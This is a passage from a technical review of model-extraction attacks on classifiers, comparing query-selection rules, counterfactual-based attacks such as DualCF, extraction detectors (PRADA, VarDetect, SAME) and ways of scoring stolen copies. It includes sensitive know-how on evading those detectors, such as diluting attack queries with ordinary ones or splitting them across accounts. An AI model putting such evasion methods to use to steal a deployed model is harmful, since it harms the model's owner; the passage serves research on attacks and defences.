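Low-confidence images did best on all three data sets, but they beat high-confidence images by only 1 point on CIFAR-10. Oddly, the mixture did worse on the monkey images than either of its components alone. High-confidence images did better in the first few rounds, which suggests that boundary queries are less useful when the query budget is small.

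The test doesn't isolate the value of diversity, because no version deliberately spreads the images out. It may not fully isolate the value of sampling near the boundary either. Keeping the noise images that the victim classifies most confidently could leave the attacker with only a few classes, while each image near a boundary involves at least two. Some of the low-confidence version's lead might therefore come from covering more classes. Counting the classes in each training set would help settle this.

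A better test of diversity would keep 6,000 low-confidence images that are also far apart, and compare them with the 6,000 of lowest confidence. Another would restart the search from new noise. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest restarts because the search struggles to find new parts of the boundary once it has converged. The CUTPURSE attack (2026) does spread out its generated inputs, but its designers built it for tabular data.

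### Boundary shift

Even queries right next to the boundary can mislead the substitute if they all lie on one side and the training data on the other side is far from it. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) studied this problem in services that return counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would alter the model's answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would approve the loan if their salary were 500 higher. Such an explanation gives an attacker a point close to the boundary without a search.

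An earlier attack trained the substitute on both the original inputs and their counterfactuals. Suppose the victim switches from "low" to "high" at 0.7. The attacker queries 0.1, and the victim returns "low" with a counterfactual at 0.71. A substitute trained on these two points will tend to put its boundary about halfway between them, at 0.405. It will then mislabel inputs between 0.405 and 0.7 as "high".

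In DualCF, the attacker sends the counterfactual, 0.71, back to the service and asks for its counterfactual. Here the service would return something like 0.69, which is "low". The attacker then trains on 0.69 and 0.71 and leaves out the original input. The victim's boundary, 0.7, is halfway between them.

For a linear classifier, one such pair can reveal the entire boundary. Take the earlier example, with weights (3, 4), a constant of −5 and an input at (3, 4). If the service always goes 0.1 past the boundary by the shortest route, the first counterfactual is (0.54, 0.72) and the second is (0.66, 0.88). Their midpoint, (0.6, 0.8), is on the boundary, and their difference, (0.12, 0.16), points in the same direction as the weights. Wang, Qian and Miao prove that this works for any linear classifier with two classes if the service finds the shortest route and stops equally far past the boundary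 each time. They leave curved boundaries as an open problem.

DualCF was tested on small neural networks, using two artificial data sets, two sets of credit records and one of house prices, with each result averaged over 100 runs. With few queries, the copies it produced agreed with the target model more often than those from the earlier counterfactual attack, or from random or core-set queries without counterfactuals. Its results also generally varied less between runs. The gaps narrowed with more queries. Adding the original inputs back into the training data improved DualCF slightly, so points far from the decision boundary seem to do little harm once there are close ones on both sides of it. DualCF makes two queries for each starting input, so a fair comparison has to count both.

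An attacker can make similar pairs without counterfactuals by bisecting between two inputs from different classes and keeping the closest point found on each side. A pool rarely contains pairs this closely matched. Bisection takes more queries than using counterfactuals, and the attacker still needs to repeat it on different parts of the boundary.

### What the victim's owner can detect

Synthesised queries can leave patterns that ordinary photographs don't. Jacobian-based augmentation starts with images that are far apart and adds altered copies that are close to their originals. This mixture can distort the bell curve of distances that the PRADA detector checks for. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reports that the detector caught all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives, although the detector later missed attacks that send natural images.

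Synthesised queries can also evade PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) lists DFME among the attacks PRADA can't detect. This may be because images from a single generator are about equally far apart, so their distances still look normal. Bisection should be easier for PRADA to detect, because each query is closer to the previous ones.

VarDetect, a detector that Pal and colleagues built in 2021, uses an encoder to turn each query into 32 numbers. They train the encoder to separate the victim's data from noisy copies of it. VarDetect compares a customer's latest 100 queries with the training data, using a measure that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. It raises an alarm when this measure passes a threshold.

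VarDetect detected uniform noise most easily and ordinary photographs least easily. On the classifiers of traffic signs and house numbers, it caught noise, altered images and photographs at a threshold of 0.5. At 1.0 it missed the photographs, and at 1.5 it also missed the altered images. A lower threshold catches more attackers but may also flag customers whose images are slightly unusual.

Pal and colleagues also tested what happens when the service blocks attackers after an alarm. For all five selection rules from their earlier image experiments, the substitutes were 6% to 16% accurate, and the rules differed by less than 4 points on any one victim. Each attack starts with a large random seed set, so the service may have blocked the attacker before the selection rule was used, and the results therefore don't show that the rules are equally easy to detect. One attack with altered images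 kept 41% to 76% accuracy, presumably because its starting images resembled the victim's data.

An attacker can evade VarDetect by sending mostly ordinary queries. On the clothing classifier, VarDetect detected attackers when 15% of their queries were part of the attack, but not when 5% were. At 5%, an attack with 30,000 queries would need 600,000 in total. The attacker could also train on the answers to the extra queries, but would need a supply of images like the victim's to send them.

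Xie and colleagues' detector, SAME, judges each query separately. It tries to reconstruct the image with a network trained on the victim's data, and checks whether a second classifier gives the reconstructed image the same answer as the victim gave the original. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 6,000 queries, catching 95% of DFME's queries meant wrongly flagging 13% of ordinary ones. The figure was 44% for photographs picked by Knockoff Nets and 57% for images altered by Jacobian-based augmentation. Altered images were harder to detect than photographs, unlike in the VarDetect tests. A slightly altered image still looks like the victim's data, and SAME can't use the rest of the customer's queries as evidence.

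Boundary sampling may also be visible in the victim model's answers. Biton Dor and Mirsky acknowledge that low-confidence inputs are rare in normal use, so the model's owner could look for customers who send many of them. Coverage sampling wouldn't necessarily produce this pattern. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest that an attacker could split the queries among several accounts, which would also make detection harder for PRADA and VarDetect, but not for SAME.

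## How should a copy be scored, and does the score change the winner?

Most comparisons of selection rules score a copy by its agreement with the victim on ordinary test data. Two models disagree only on inputs that fall between their boundaries, so misplacing a boundary where real data is scarce lowers the score only a little. The same error can lower the score much more if the test inputs are spread evenly or concentrated near the boundary.

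Suppose a victim model takes inputs between 0 and 1 and returns "low" below 0.5, "high" from 0.5 to 0.97, and "low" again above 0.97. Copy A, trained on spread-out queries, has both boundaries but puts the first at 0.4. Copy B, trained on queries close to 0.5, places that boundary exactly but misses the second. Of 100 ordinary test inputs, A gets 2 wrong, all between 0.4 and 0.5, and B gets 10 wrong, all above 0.97.

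| Test inputs | Copy A's agreement | Copy B's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary inputs | 98% | 90% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 90% | 97% |
| Uniform within 0.05 of either switch | 72% | 83% |

Copy A wins the first test and copy B wins the other two, so the choice of test changes the winner. With images, uniformly random inputs test the boundary less directly, because they look like static and the victim may assign almost all of them to a few classes.

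### Which inputs should the copy match?

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as agreement on inputs from a chosen distribution, so its value depends on which distribution is chosen. An attacker preparing adversarial examples should care about agreement on slightly altered images, while one planning membership inference should care about agreement on ordinary data, including outliers. Agreement on the victim's test set measures fidelity only on ordinary data.

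Of the goals that Jagielski and colleagues distinguish, accuracy is the easiest and functional equivalence the hardest. A functionally equivalent copy gives the victim's answer on every possible input, which would remove the need to choose a score, but it can be out of reach. They prove that some small networks return zero on almost every input, so an attacker has to search for the rare exceptions. If each input value has 256 possible levels, copying a two-layer network nine neurons wide can take on the order of 256³ queries, or about 17 million, in the worst case, whatever rule is used to select them.

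### How training limits agreement

Random variation in training limits how often a copy can agree with the victim, however good the queries are. When two copies trained on the same answers disagree on an input, at least one must differ from the victim. If they disagree on 6% of inputs, their average agreement with the victim can't exceed 97%.

The Fashion-MNIST limits given earlier, 93.4% and 93.7%, were for ordinary test images. In the same experiment, which repeated the training ten times, Jagielski and colleagues found much more variation on other inputs:

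| Training | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting values and data order | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Same starting values and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Matching the randomness added 0.3 points on test images but 6.5 points on adversarial examples. The remaining variation came from the graphics processor, which doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order. Test images typical of their class were the easiest to match. Chance has a larger effect near the boundary, so a comparison there needs more repeated runs than one on ordinary test data.

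The limit applies only to ordinary training on a fixed set of answers, and Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), exceeded it by changing both. Their method, MEBooster, uses some queries to estimate good starting values for the copy, makes each of the copy's layers five times as wide, and then trains it further on all the victim's answers. Combined with MAZE, one of the generator attacks described earlier, it reached 96.50% agreement on Fashion-MNIST with 10 million queries. With DFME and 50 million queries, it reached 98.99% on CIFAR-10. Pal and colleagues' attack reached only 94.25% when Xiao and colleagues gave it the victim's training data, settings and starting values.

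These budgets are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in most comparisons of selection rules, and the victims returned full probabilities. The results show that better training and more queries can raise the limit, but they don't show that better selection from a small pool can.

### Adversarial examples made on the copy

Transfer measures how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the victim. Pal and colleagues tested it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount to increase the copy's loss. They used a shift of 0.25, which is a quarter of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

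The main paper doesn't give the query budget for this test, so the table compares transfer with each rule's mean agreement over the five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Data set | Score | Random | K-center | DFAL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Agreement | 95.51 | 96.74 | 96.74 | 97.29 |
| MNIST | Transfer | 49.77 | 47.75 | 59.55 | 53.08 |
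| CIFAR-10 | Agreement | 71.24 | 72.22 | 71.36 | 71.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 85.76 | 85.26 | 84.25 | 84.30 |
| Traffic signs | Agreement | 78.18 | 81.45 | 80.79 | 81.35 |
| Traffic signs | Transfer | 93.41 | 93.45 | 93.83 | 93.34 |

The strategy with the highest agreement never has the highest transfer. On MNIST, k-center and DFAL have the same average agreement, but on transfer DFAL is almost 12 points ahead and k-center falls below random selection. Combining the two gives the best agreement but trails DFAL by 6.5 points on transfer. These results would be expected if DFAL's queries gave the copy more information about the victim's decision boundary, and k-center then discarded some of the queries closest to that boundary when the two were combined.

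The CIFAR-10 results don't fit that explanation. Random selection has the lowest agreement and the highest transfer, while DFAL has the lowest transfer. But the whole range is only 1.5 points, and Pal and colleagues report single scores. On the traffic signs, the range is half a point, too small to rank the rules even before allowing for variation in training.

The test may also have been too easy on those two data sets. Pal and colleagues count every altered image that the victim misclassifies, including any it would have misclassified without the change. A change of 0.25 per pixel is large enough that random noise of the same size might fool the victim fairly often. Measuring how often it does would show how much of an 85% score depends on the copy.

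Pal and colleagues measure transfer over all altered images, while Oliynyk and colleagues include only those that fool the copy. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, and 60 of them fool the copy. The victim misclassifies 45 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Transfer is 55% (55 of 100) by Pal and colleagues' definition and 75% (45 of 60) by Oliynyk and colleagues' definition.

Larger changes also generally produce higher transfer scores, and this effect can outweigh the difference between two extraction attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the maximum change for 12 papers. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and the methods of making the examples also varied. Transfer scores are therefore of little use for comparing attacks from different papers.

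### A larger reversal

Xiao and colleagues used a smaller change, 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The table shows three attacks without MEBooster. The last column is the accuracy of membership inference on the copy.

| Attack | Agreement | Transfer | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 91.35% | 85.40% | 71.75% |
| Pal and colleagues' attack | 83.54% | 39.35% | 68.00% |
| MAZE | 68.82% | 69.72% | 61.87% |

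Pal and colleagues' attack beats MAZE by 15 points on agreement but loses by 30 on transfer. An attacker who wanted adversarial examples would prefer MAZE's copy, while one who wanted membership inference would prefer Pal and colleagues' copy, which was made from photographs. MEBooster raised both attacks' scores on all three measures without changing which attack scored higher on each.

This reversal is far too large to be explained by rounding or chance in the test images, but it isn't evidence about selection rules. DFME and MAZE each had 50 million synthesised queries. Pal and colleagues' attack used every photograph in its pool of 50,000, so the selection rule couldn't change which photographs were used. The difference may come from the kind of query, the thousandfold difference in the number of queries, or both.

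### Copying a victim's robustness

Agreement can also fail to show whether a copy resists adversarial examples. Some owners use adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images so that small changes rarely alter its answer. The labels such a victim gives to natural images show which side of its decision boundary each image is on, but not how far the image is from that boundary. A copy can match all those labels even if its own boundary runs very close to the images.

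Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (2023), designed Boundary Entropy Searching Thief (BEST) to copy both accuracy and robustness. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 natural images and add random noise to each.
2. Alter each image in small steps to bring the substitute's class probabilities closer to equality, without moving it more than a fixed distance from the original.
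3. Send the altered images to the victim and record its top classes.
4. Train the substitute on these answers, then repeat with the next batch.

The paper calls an input an uncertain example when the gap between the highest and lowest class probability is small. With three classes, probabilities of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) have a gap of 0.01. A tie between two classes at (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a gap of 0.5, even though it is on a boundary. BEST therefore moves images towards places where all the classes meet, as QEDG's harmony loss does. BEST has no separate rule for coverage, so the variety in its queries comes from the natural images.

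Li and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 victim. They gave the attacker half of the usual test set, 5,000 images, and scored the copies on the other 5,000. The table shows the copies at the end of training. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the copy still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks aimed at the copy itself. The older attack with altered images is the Jacobian-based augmentation described earlier.

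| Queries | Accuracy | Agreement | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 74.12% | 81.58% | 1.92% |
| Altered images, older attack | 63.96% | 71.36% | 12.08% |
| BEST | 71.50% | 82.34% | 29.12% |

Natural images produced the most accurate copy, and its agreement was within a point of BEST's. With 5,000 test images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the two methods tie if the copies are scored by agreement alone. But the copy from natural images classified almost no attacked images correctly, while BEST's classified 29% of them correctly.

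However, BEST may have used more queries. As printed, its algorithm sends new altered images on every pass through the attacker's set. Ten passes over 5,000 images would take 50,000 queries, while an attacker using unaltered images would need only 5,000. Some of the gain in robustness could come from the extra answers. The test also has no version of BEST that spreads its queries more widely, so it supports querying near the boundary but doesn't show whether adding coverage would help.

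### Copies with equal scores

Two copies can agree with the victim equally often and still give different outputs on particular inputs. If each matches the victim on 95% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on as many as 10%, because each may differ from the victim on a different 5%.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* measures how much this happens on three tasks built from US census data: predicting whether a person has a high income, has a job, or has stayed in the same home for a year. For each task and attack, the researchers extracted one copy and made thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its neurons. They then used two measures:

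- Discrepancy is the share of people on whom the most different variant disagrees with the original copy.
- Ambiguity is the share of people on whom at least one variant disagrees with it.

Agreement with the victim stayed high with up to 3% of neurons switched off. Discrepancy was 8% to 10% for income, about 4% to 5% for employment, and close to zero for moving home. Ambiguity was much higher, at 20% to 74% for income, 28% to 65% for employment, and 40% to 100% for moving home. The variants also differed in how evenly they treated Black and white people, for example in how often they gave each group a positive prediction.

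High ambiguity can be less serious than it sounds, because a person counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants at a setting changes their prediction. If each variant independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. That would explain how ambiguity for moving home could reach 100% when no single variant differed much from the copy. Discrepancy is the better guide to how far one copy might differ from another.

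The variants were all made by switching off parts of one copy, so they don't show whether boundary and coverage sampling produce different mistakes. Researchers could test that by comparing the outputs of copies made with each sampling rule on the same inputs. If copies made with different rules disagreed no more often than copies from repeated runs of one rule, the choice of rule would matter little beyond its effect on the overall score.

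### Recommendations for evaluating attacks

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on image classifiers and found that no measure of success appeared in all of them. The papers also made different assumptions about what the attacker knows. The reviewers sorted them by the attacker's data, the victim's outputs and whether the two models shared an architecture, which gives 24 groups. No group had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none. The reviewers argue that only attacks in the same group can be compared fairly.

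Their main recommendations for experiments are:

- State the attacker's data, the victim's outputs, what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, any pretrained models, and the query budget.
- Include the validation set in the budget if the victim labelled it.
- Check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the victim's training or test data.
- Compare a new attack with earlier ones that make the same assumptions.
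- Report both accuracy and agreement, along with the victim's own accuracy, and leave the standard test set unchanged.
- Relate the number of queries to the complexity of the victim or its task.
- Run an ablation for every new part of the attack.

They also encourage researchers to try attacks on real services and against defences, publish failures, release code and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

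These recommendations would prevent several of the problems in the comparisons of selection rules. But they don't include repeating runs or reporting confidence intervals, so a researcher could follow all of them and still mistake a lucky run for a better rule.

### A fair test of a combined strategy

A fair test would include all six runs of the ablation described earlier: random selection, each component alone, the two half-random versions and the combination. It would also train the copy built from random queries for as many rounds as the others, whereas Pal and colleagues trained that copy only once.

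The query budget has to include every answer from the victim, including those used for the seed set, validation, tuning and any search near the boundary. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries tries five filter widths on the victim and reports the best one. If each trial used 10,000 fresh queries, the attacker used 50,000 in total, and random selection should get 50,000 as well.

The researcher can tune without using any of the query budget by training practice victims on other public data, tuning every rule on them with equal effort, and fixing the settings before querying the real victim. Queries to a practice victim don't count because a real attacker could train one too. The settings may transfer badly if the practice task is too different, but a real attacker would face the same problem. The researcher also shouldn't use test scores to decide when to stop training, since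 an attacker wouldn't have them.

Each run should start every rule from the same seed set and the same initial network, so that the researcher can subtract one rule's score from another's within the run. With n runs, an average difference of m and a standard deviation of s between the differences, the 95% interval is

m ± t × s/√n

where t is a multiplier that falls from 2.78 with five runs to about 2 with many. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs give an interval of ±2.5 points, ten give ±1.4, and it takes about 64 to reach ±0.5. Half a point is the combination's average lead over DFAL in Pal and colleagues' published image experiments.

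More runs on one task can't show that a result holds on another. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 45 used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only eight used CIFAR-100. A fair test should include tasks with few and many classes, at least one task that doesn't use images, and more than one victim for each task. It should report results for each task separately, because an average could hide a combination that helps on one task and hurts on another.

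Query budgets should vary as well. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, and some fewer than 100. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used between 10,000 and 50,000.

The researcher should choose the main score before seeing any results, based on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to steal a working model, the main score should be the copy's accuracy, reported beside the victim's. If the attacker wants the copy for reconnaissance, the test should also measure how often the copy and the victim agree on inputs near the victim's decision boundary. The researcher can use the victim to generate these inputs, so that every copy is tested on the same ones. To test whether adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the victim, the researcher should fix the method and size of the perturbation,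 and use random noise of the same size as a control.

Such a test takes a lot of compute. Six rules, five tasks, three budgets and ten runs make 900 attacks. An attack with a seed set and ten rounds of selection trains 11 networks, so the total is 9,900 networks. Researchers with less compute could use smaller networks or fewer budgets. Cutting the number of runs would reduce the compute just as much, but could leave the intervals too wide to distinguish the combination from its better component.

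## Under what conditions does combining help?

Combining boundary and coverage sampling should help when each finds useful queries that the other would miss. How often that happens may depend on the budget, the pool and the victim's output, among other things. Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary active learning, and how well it applies to extraction depends mainly on the attacker's data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* tested attackers who queried only the victim's own training data. Their copies were about equally accurate whether they trained on the victim's probabilities, its top classes or the true labels. Extraction is therefore almost the same problem as active learning for these attackers, but not for an attacker whose pool consists of unrelated photographs.

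### Query budget

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large budgets call for opposite strategies. In their model, a share p of the data lies in a region that is easy to learn and the rest in a region that is hard to learn. The error in the easy region after n labels is E(n), and the error in the hard region is E(αn), where a small α means that each label there teaches the learner less. If the learner spreads m labels at random, the total error is

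p E(pm) + (1 − p) E(α(1 − p)m)

Moving a few labels from the hard region to the easy one reduces this error as long as

p |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) |E′(α(1 − p)m)|

where E′ is the slope of E. In Hacohen and colleagues' example, E(m) = e⁻ᵐ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. The left side is then 0.8e^(−0.8m) and the right side is 0.02e^(−0.02m). At the start, a label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as much as one in the hard region. The two are equal when m is about 4.7, and by m = 10 a label in the hard region is worth about 60 times as much. The values of m are only illustrative, since a real network needs far more labels.

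For deep networks, Hacohen and colleagues treat typical images as the easy region. Their method, TypiClust, learns features from the unlabelled pool, clusters the images, and picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. An image is typical if its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours is small. With one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection, while entropy, margin, k-center and BADGE matched it or did worse. At larger budgets, the uncertainty methods overtook TypiClust.

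By this standard, most extraction budgets are large. At Pal and colleagues' smallest budget, the seed set alone averaged 100 queries per class for the ten-class victims and 23 per class for the traffic signs. But the substitute probably learns less from a photograph unlike the victim's data than from a typical image in that data, so 10,000 such photographs may be worth only a much smaller number of typical images. In the graph attacks with 10 or 100 queries, k-means beat entropy by a wide margin, which fits the theory better.

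### Moving from coverage to uncertainty

Uncertainty Herding is a method that relies mostly on coverage when labels are scarce and mostly on uncertainty when there are many. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, score a set S of labelled inputs by how much of the pool's uncertainty it covers:

(1/N) × Σ U(x) × max over z in S of exp(−‖g(x) − g(z)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the N inputs in the pool. U(x) is the network's uncertainty about x, g(x) is a list of features from a separate, fixed network, and σ sets how far each labelled input's influence extends. The method repeatedly adds the input that raises this score the most.

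Suppose the pool has inputs at 0, 1, 2 and 10, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and none has a label yet. With a radius of 2, the input at 1 also covers its neighbours and adds 0.61 to the sum, compared with 0.50 for the input at 10, so the method picks the input at 1. With a radius of 0.5, the input at 1 covers almost nothing but itself and adds only 0.31, so the method picks the input at 10.

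Bae and colleagues adjust two settings as the labels accumulate:

- The radius is the smallest distance between any two labelled inputs. It shrinks as labels are added, which moves the method towards pure uncertainty sampling.
- The temperature is a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Bae and colleagues choose the value that best matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out labels. An inaccurate early network usually gets a high temperature, which makes all the uncertainties similar and leaves coverage to decide.

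The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with random selection. MaxHerding is the same method with every uncertainty set to 1, so it uses coverage alone. "Shortlist, then k-means" clusters only the uncertain inputs, which makes it the closest rule here to the DFAL and k-center filter.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, low budget | Middle | High | CIFAR-100, low budget | Middle | High |
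|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| K-center | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 |
| MaxHerding | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | −2.2 |
| Shortlist, then k-means | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| BADGE | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Uncertainty Herding, which combines margin and MaxHerding, beat both at every budget. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, its average lead over the better of the two was 1.0 points at low budgets, 1.6 at middle ones and 0.8 at high ones (calculated from the reported results). MaxHerding alone was still well ahead of margin at middle budgets, where the combined method's lead was largest. However, Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between low, middle and high budgets by hand, and averaged the results over only three to five runs.

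A fixed combination did much worse. When Bae and colleagues kept the radius and temperature constant, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding at low and middle budgets and worse than margin at high ones. The shortlist with k-means also did worse than either margin or MaxHerding in all six columns. Attackers who use one filter width throughout an attack risk similar results.

K-center's results don't carry over to extraction as easily. K-center did worse than random selection in all 13 of Bae and colleagues' comparisons, but averaged 1.8 points better than random in Pal and colleagues' published image experiments. Pal and colleagues measure distance between the substitute's probabilities, which can lead k-center to select inputs the substitute is uncertain about. This may explain some of the difference.

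None of the work discussed here tests Uncertainty Herding for model extraction. An attacker could run it by taking the features from the unlabelled pool and the held-out labels from the validation queries. But the method covers dense parts of the pool, and in a pool of everyday photographs those may be unrelated to the victim's task.

Pal and colleagues' results don't show a clear effect of budget. Across their four image sets, the combination's average lead over k-center was −0.3 points at 10,000 queries, 1.3 at 15,000, 1.1 at 20,000, 0.1 at 25,000 and 0.4 at 30,000 (arithmetic). Most of the lead at 15,000 comes from Fashion-MNIST, so the higher values in the middle are weak evidence for Bae and colleagues' findings. Without that data set, the averages are −1.1, 0.2, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.4.

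An attacker would also need to know whether a budget counts as small before choosing a rule. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test called SelectAL, which chooses between a low-budget and a high-budget rule. It reached the same decisions when its designers changed the rules used in the test. But Bae and colleagues couldn't reproduce its reported performance, and got inconsistent estimates of whether their budget was low or high. They also note that SelectAL needs many rounds of retraining and many held-out labels, which would use up part of an attacker's budget.

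### Batch size

A boundary rule is more likely to pick near-duplicate queries when the batch is larger, so adding coverage should help more with larger batches. The graph attack CEGA fits this explanation, since it queries one node at a time and gains almost nothing from its diversity score.

Pal and colleagues halved the batch size from 700 queries to 350 by running 20 rounds instead of 10 at a budget of 10,000. Agreement rose by 5.3 points on Fashion-MNIST but by less than 1 point on the other image sets.

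This test can't show whether smaller batches make combining more or less useful, because Pal and colleagues report only the winning rule for each data set. With ten rounds, the combination won on Fashion-MNIST, k-center on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and DFAL on the traffic signs. They don't say whether the same rules won with 20 rounds. If the combination did win again on Fashion-MNIST, the gain could have come from more frequent retraining, the longer shortlist relative to the batch, or chance. The shortlist stayed at 10,000 inputs while the batch halved, so the shortlist went from about 14 to about 29 times the batch size.

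A better test would run DFAL, k-center and the combination at both batch sizes. If near-copies are the problem, DFAL should improve more than the combination as the batches get smaller.

### Filter width

Pal and colleagues set the shortlist's length to the total budget, so as the budget grows, their filter removes a smaller share of the pool and the combination should behave more like pure k-center.

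The scores are consistent with this. Across the four image sets in Pal and colleagues' preprint, the combination's agreement at 30,000 queries differed from k-center's by an average of 0.4 points and from DFAL's by 1.7. At 10,000 queries, the differences were 1.3 and 2.3 points. These averages are calculated from the reported scores and ignore which rule was ahead. All the rules may become more alike as they query more of the pool, but DFAL and k-center were still 1.3 points apart at 30,000 queries. Each score comes from one run, so this evidence is only suggestive.

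If DFAL's contribution fades as the filter widens, the results at 30,000 are weak evidence about how useful boundary sampling is at large budgets. To separate the effect of shortlist width from that of budget, an attacker could test shortlists of 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 inputs at every budget large enough to require them. The best width might also change during an attack. Bae and colleagues' results suggest starting with a wide shortlist, which relies on coverage, and narrowing it as the substitute improves. Pal and colleagues' filter instead becomes slightly less selective during an attack, because the shortlist stays the same length while the pool of unqueried inputs shrinks.

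### The attacker's pool

When the pool is unlike the victim's data, the substitute's uncertainty is a less useful guide to choosing queries. Suppose the victim classifies digits, and the substitute gives a photograph of a bridge a 50% chance of being a 3 and a 50% chance of being an 8. Querying the victim shows the attacker which digit it assigns to the bridge. This helps the attacker copy the victim's behavior on real digits only if the victim relies on the same features for both, such as closed loops.

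*Beyond Labeling Oracles* gives the example of a victim model whose decision boundary is the line y = αx for x between 20 and 80. The real data lies in that range, so it is the only part the attacker cares about. If the same line continues outside the range, any two queries are enough to find α. If the boundary follows a different line on each side of the range, the attacker must learn five numbers, which takes at least six queries. With two different lines on each side, the attacker must learn nine numbers, which takes at least ten. An attacker who doesn't know where the real data lies can't tell which part of the boundary matters.

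To test this on real models, the researchers altered the victim so that it returned its real prediction only when it was confident, and false but consistent answers otherwise. This made queries from outside the victim's data much less useful, especially for attackers who had little of that data. Boundary sampling would probably do badly against such a victim because it selects low-confidence inputs. Coverage sampling would at least include some inputs that the victim classifies confidently.

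The experiments also show how much an attacker gains from having some of the victim's training data. With a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 victim's training images and no other queries, the attacker's copy reached 79.21% accuracy. With 50% it reached 92.09%, compared with the victim's 95.54%. On MNLI, a task of classifying how two sentences are related, the copies scored 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with the victim's 83.64%. Adding other data to the CIFAR-10 attack improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the victim's data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

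The 12.9-point increase on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the usual gap between selection rules, but it comes from having both more data and more relevant data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* also didn't test k-center, DFAL or their combination. The result supports collecting better data before refining the selection rule, but doesn't show that the rule is unimportant once the pool is fixed.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that a badly matched query pool can ruin an attack. They reproduced Knockoff Nets with 100,000 randomly drawn ImageNet photographs and no adaptive selection. They copied four victim models, which classified everyday objects, birds, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, and the copies were 70.9% to 94.8% accurate. When they queried the same victims with retinal scans instead, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. Retinal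 scans also look alike, so their lack of variety may have reduced accuracy as much as their lack of relevance.

Two smaller results support the same conclusion. Pal and colleagues tried CIFAR-10, a less varied pool than ImageNet, and got consistently lower agreement, although they don't give the figures. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) attacked a graph classifier trained on the NCI109 data set using three different pools, and the copies got worse as the pool became less like NCI109.

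Combining uncertainty and coverage doesn't directly measure whether an input is relevant. The certainty reward in Knockoff Nets is meant to do this, and a filter applied to the pool before the attack might do it too. AugSteal, an attack described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, filters its data using Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of an image led to a prediction, and then applies active selection. It also creates new training images by mixing existing ones, so its overall success wouldn't show how much the filter helped.

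### The victim's output

Pal and colleagues found that soft labels made far more difference than the choice between k-center, DFAL and their combination. At 10,000 queries, switching from hard to soft labels raised agreement by 13.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.2 on the traffic-sign dataset. With hard labels at the same budget, the gap between the best and worst of the three rules was 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on the traffic-sign dataset.

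Soft labels could make boundary sampling less important and coverage more important, because the attacker learns how close the victim came to choosing another class even when the input is some way from the boundary. But soft labels are also especially informative where several classes have similar probabilities, which would favour boundary sampling. Pal and colleagues again report only the winning rule for each data set, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

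The value of soft labels also depends on the pool. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 victim's data filled the rest of the budget with random images. Soft labels raised the copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With photographs of house numbers instead of random images, the increase was from 68.14% to 75.33%. An attacker with 10% of the victim's data and random images gained only 1.25 points from soft labels.

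Atli and colleagues argue that soft labels matter more when the victim has more classes:

| Victim | Classes | Copy's accuracy, soft labels | Copy's accuracy, hard labels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
| CUBS-200 birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
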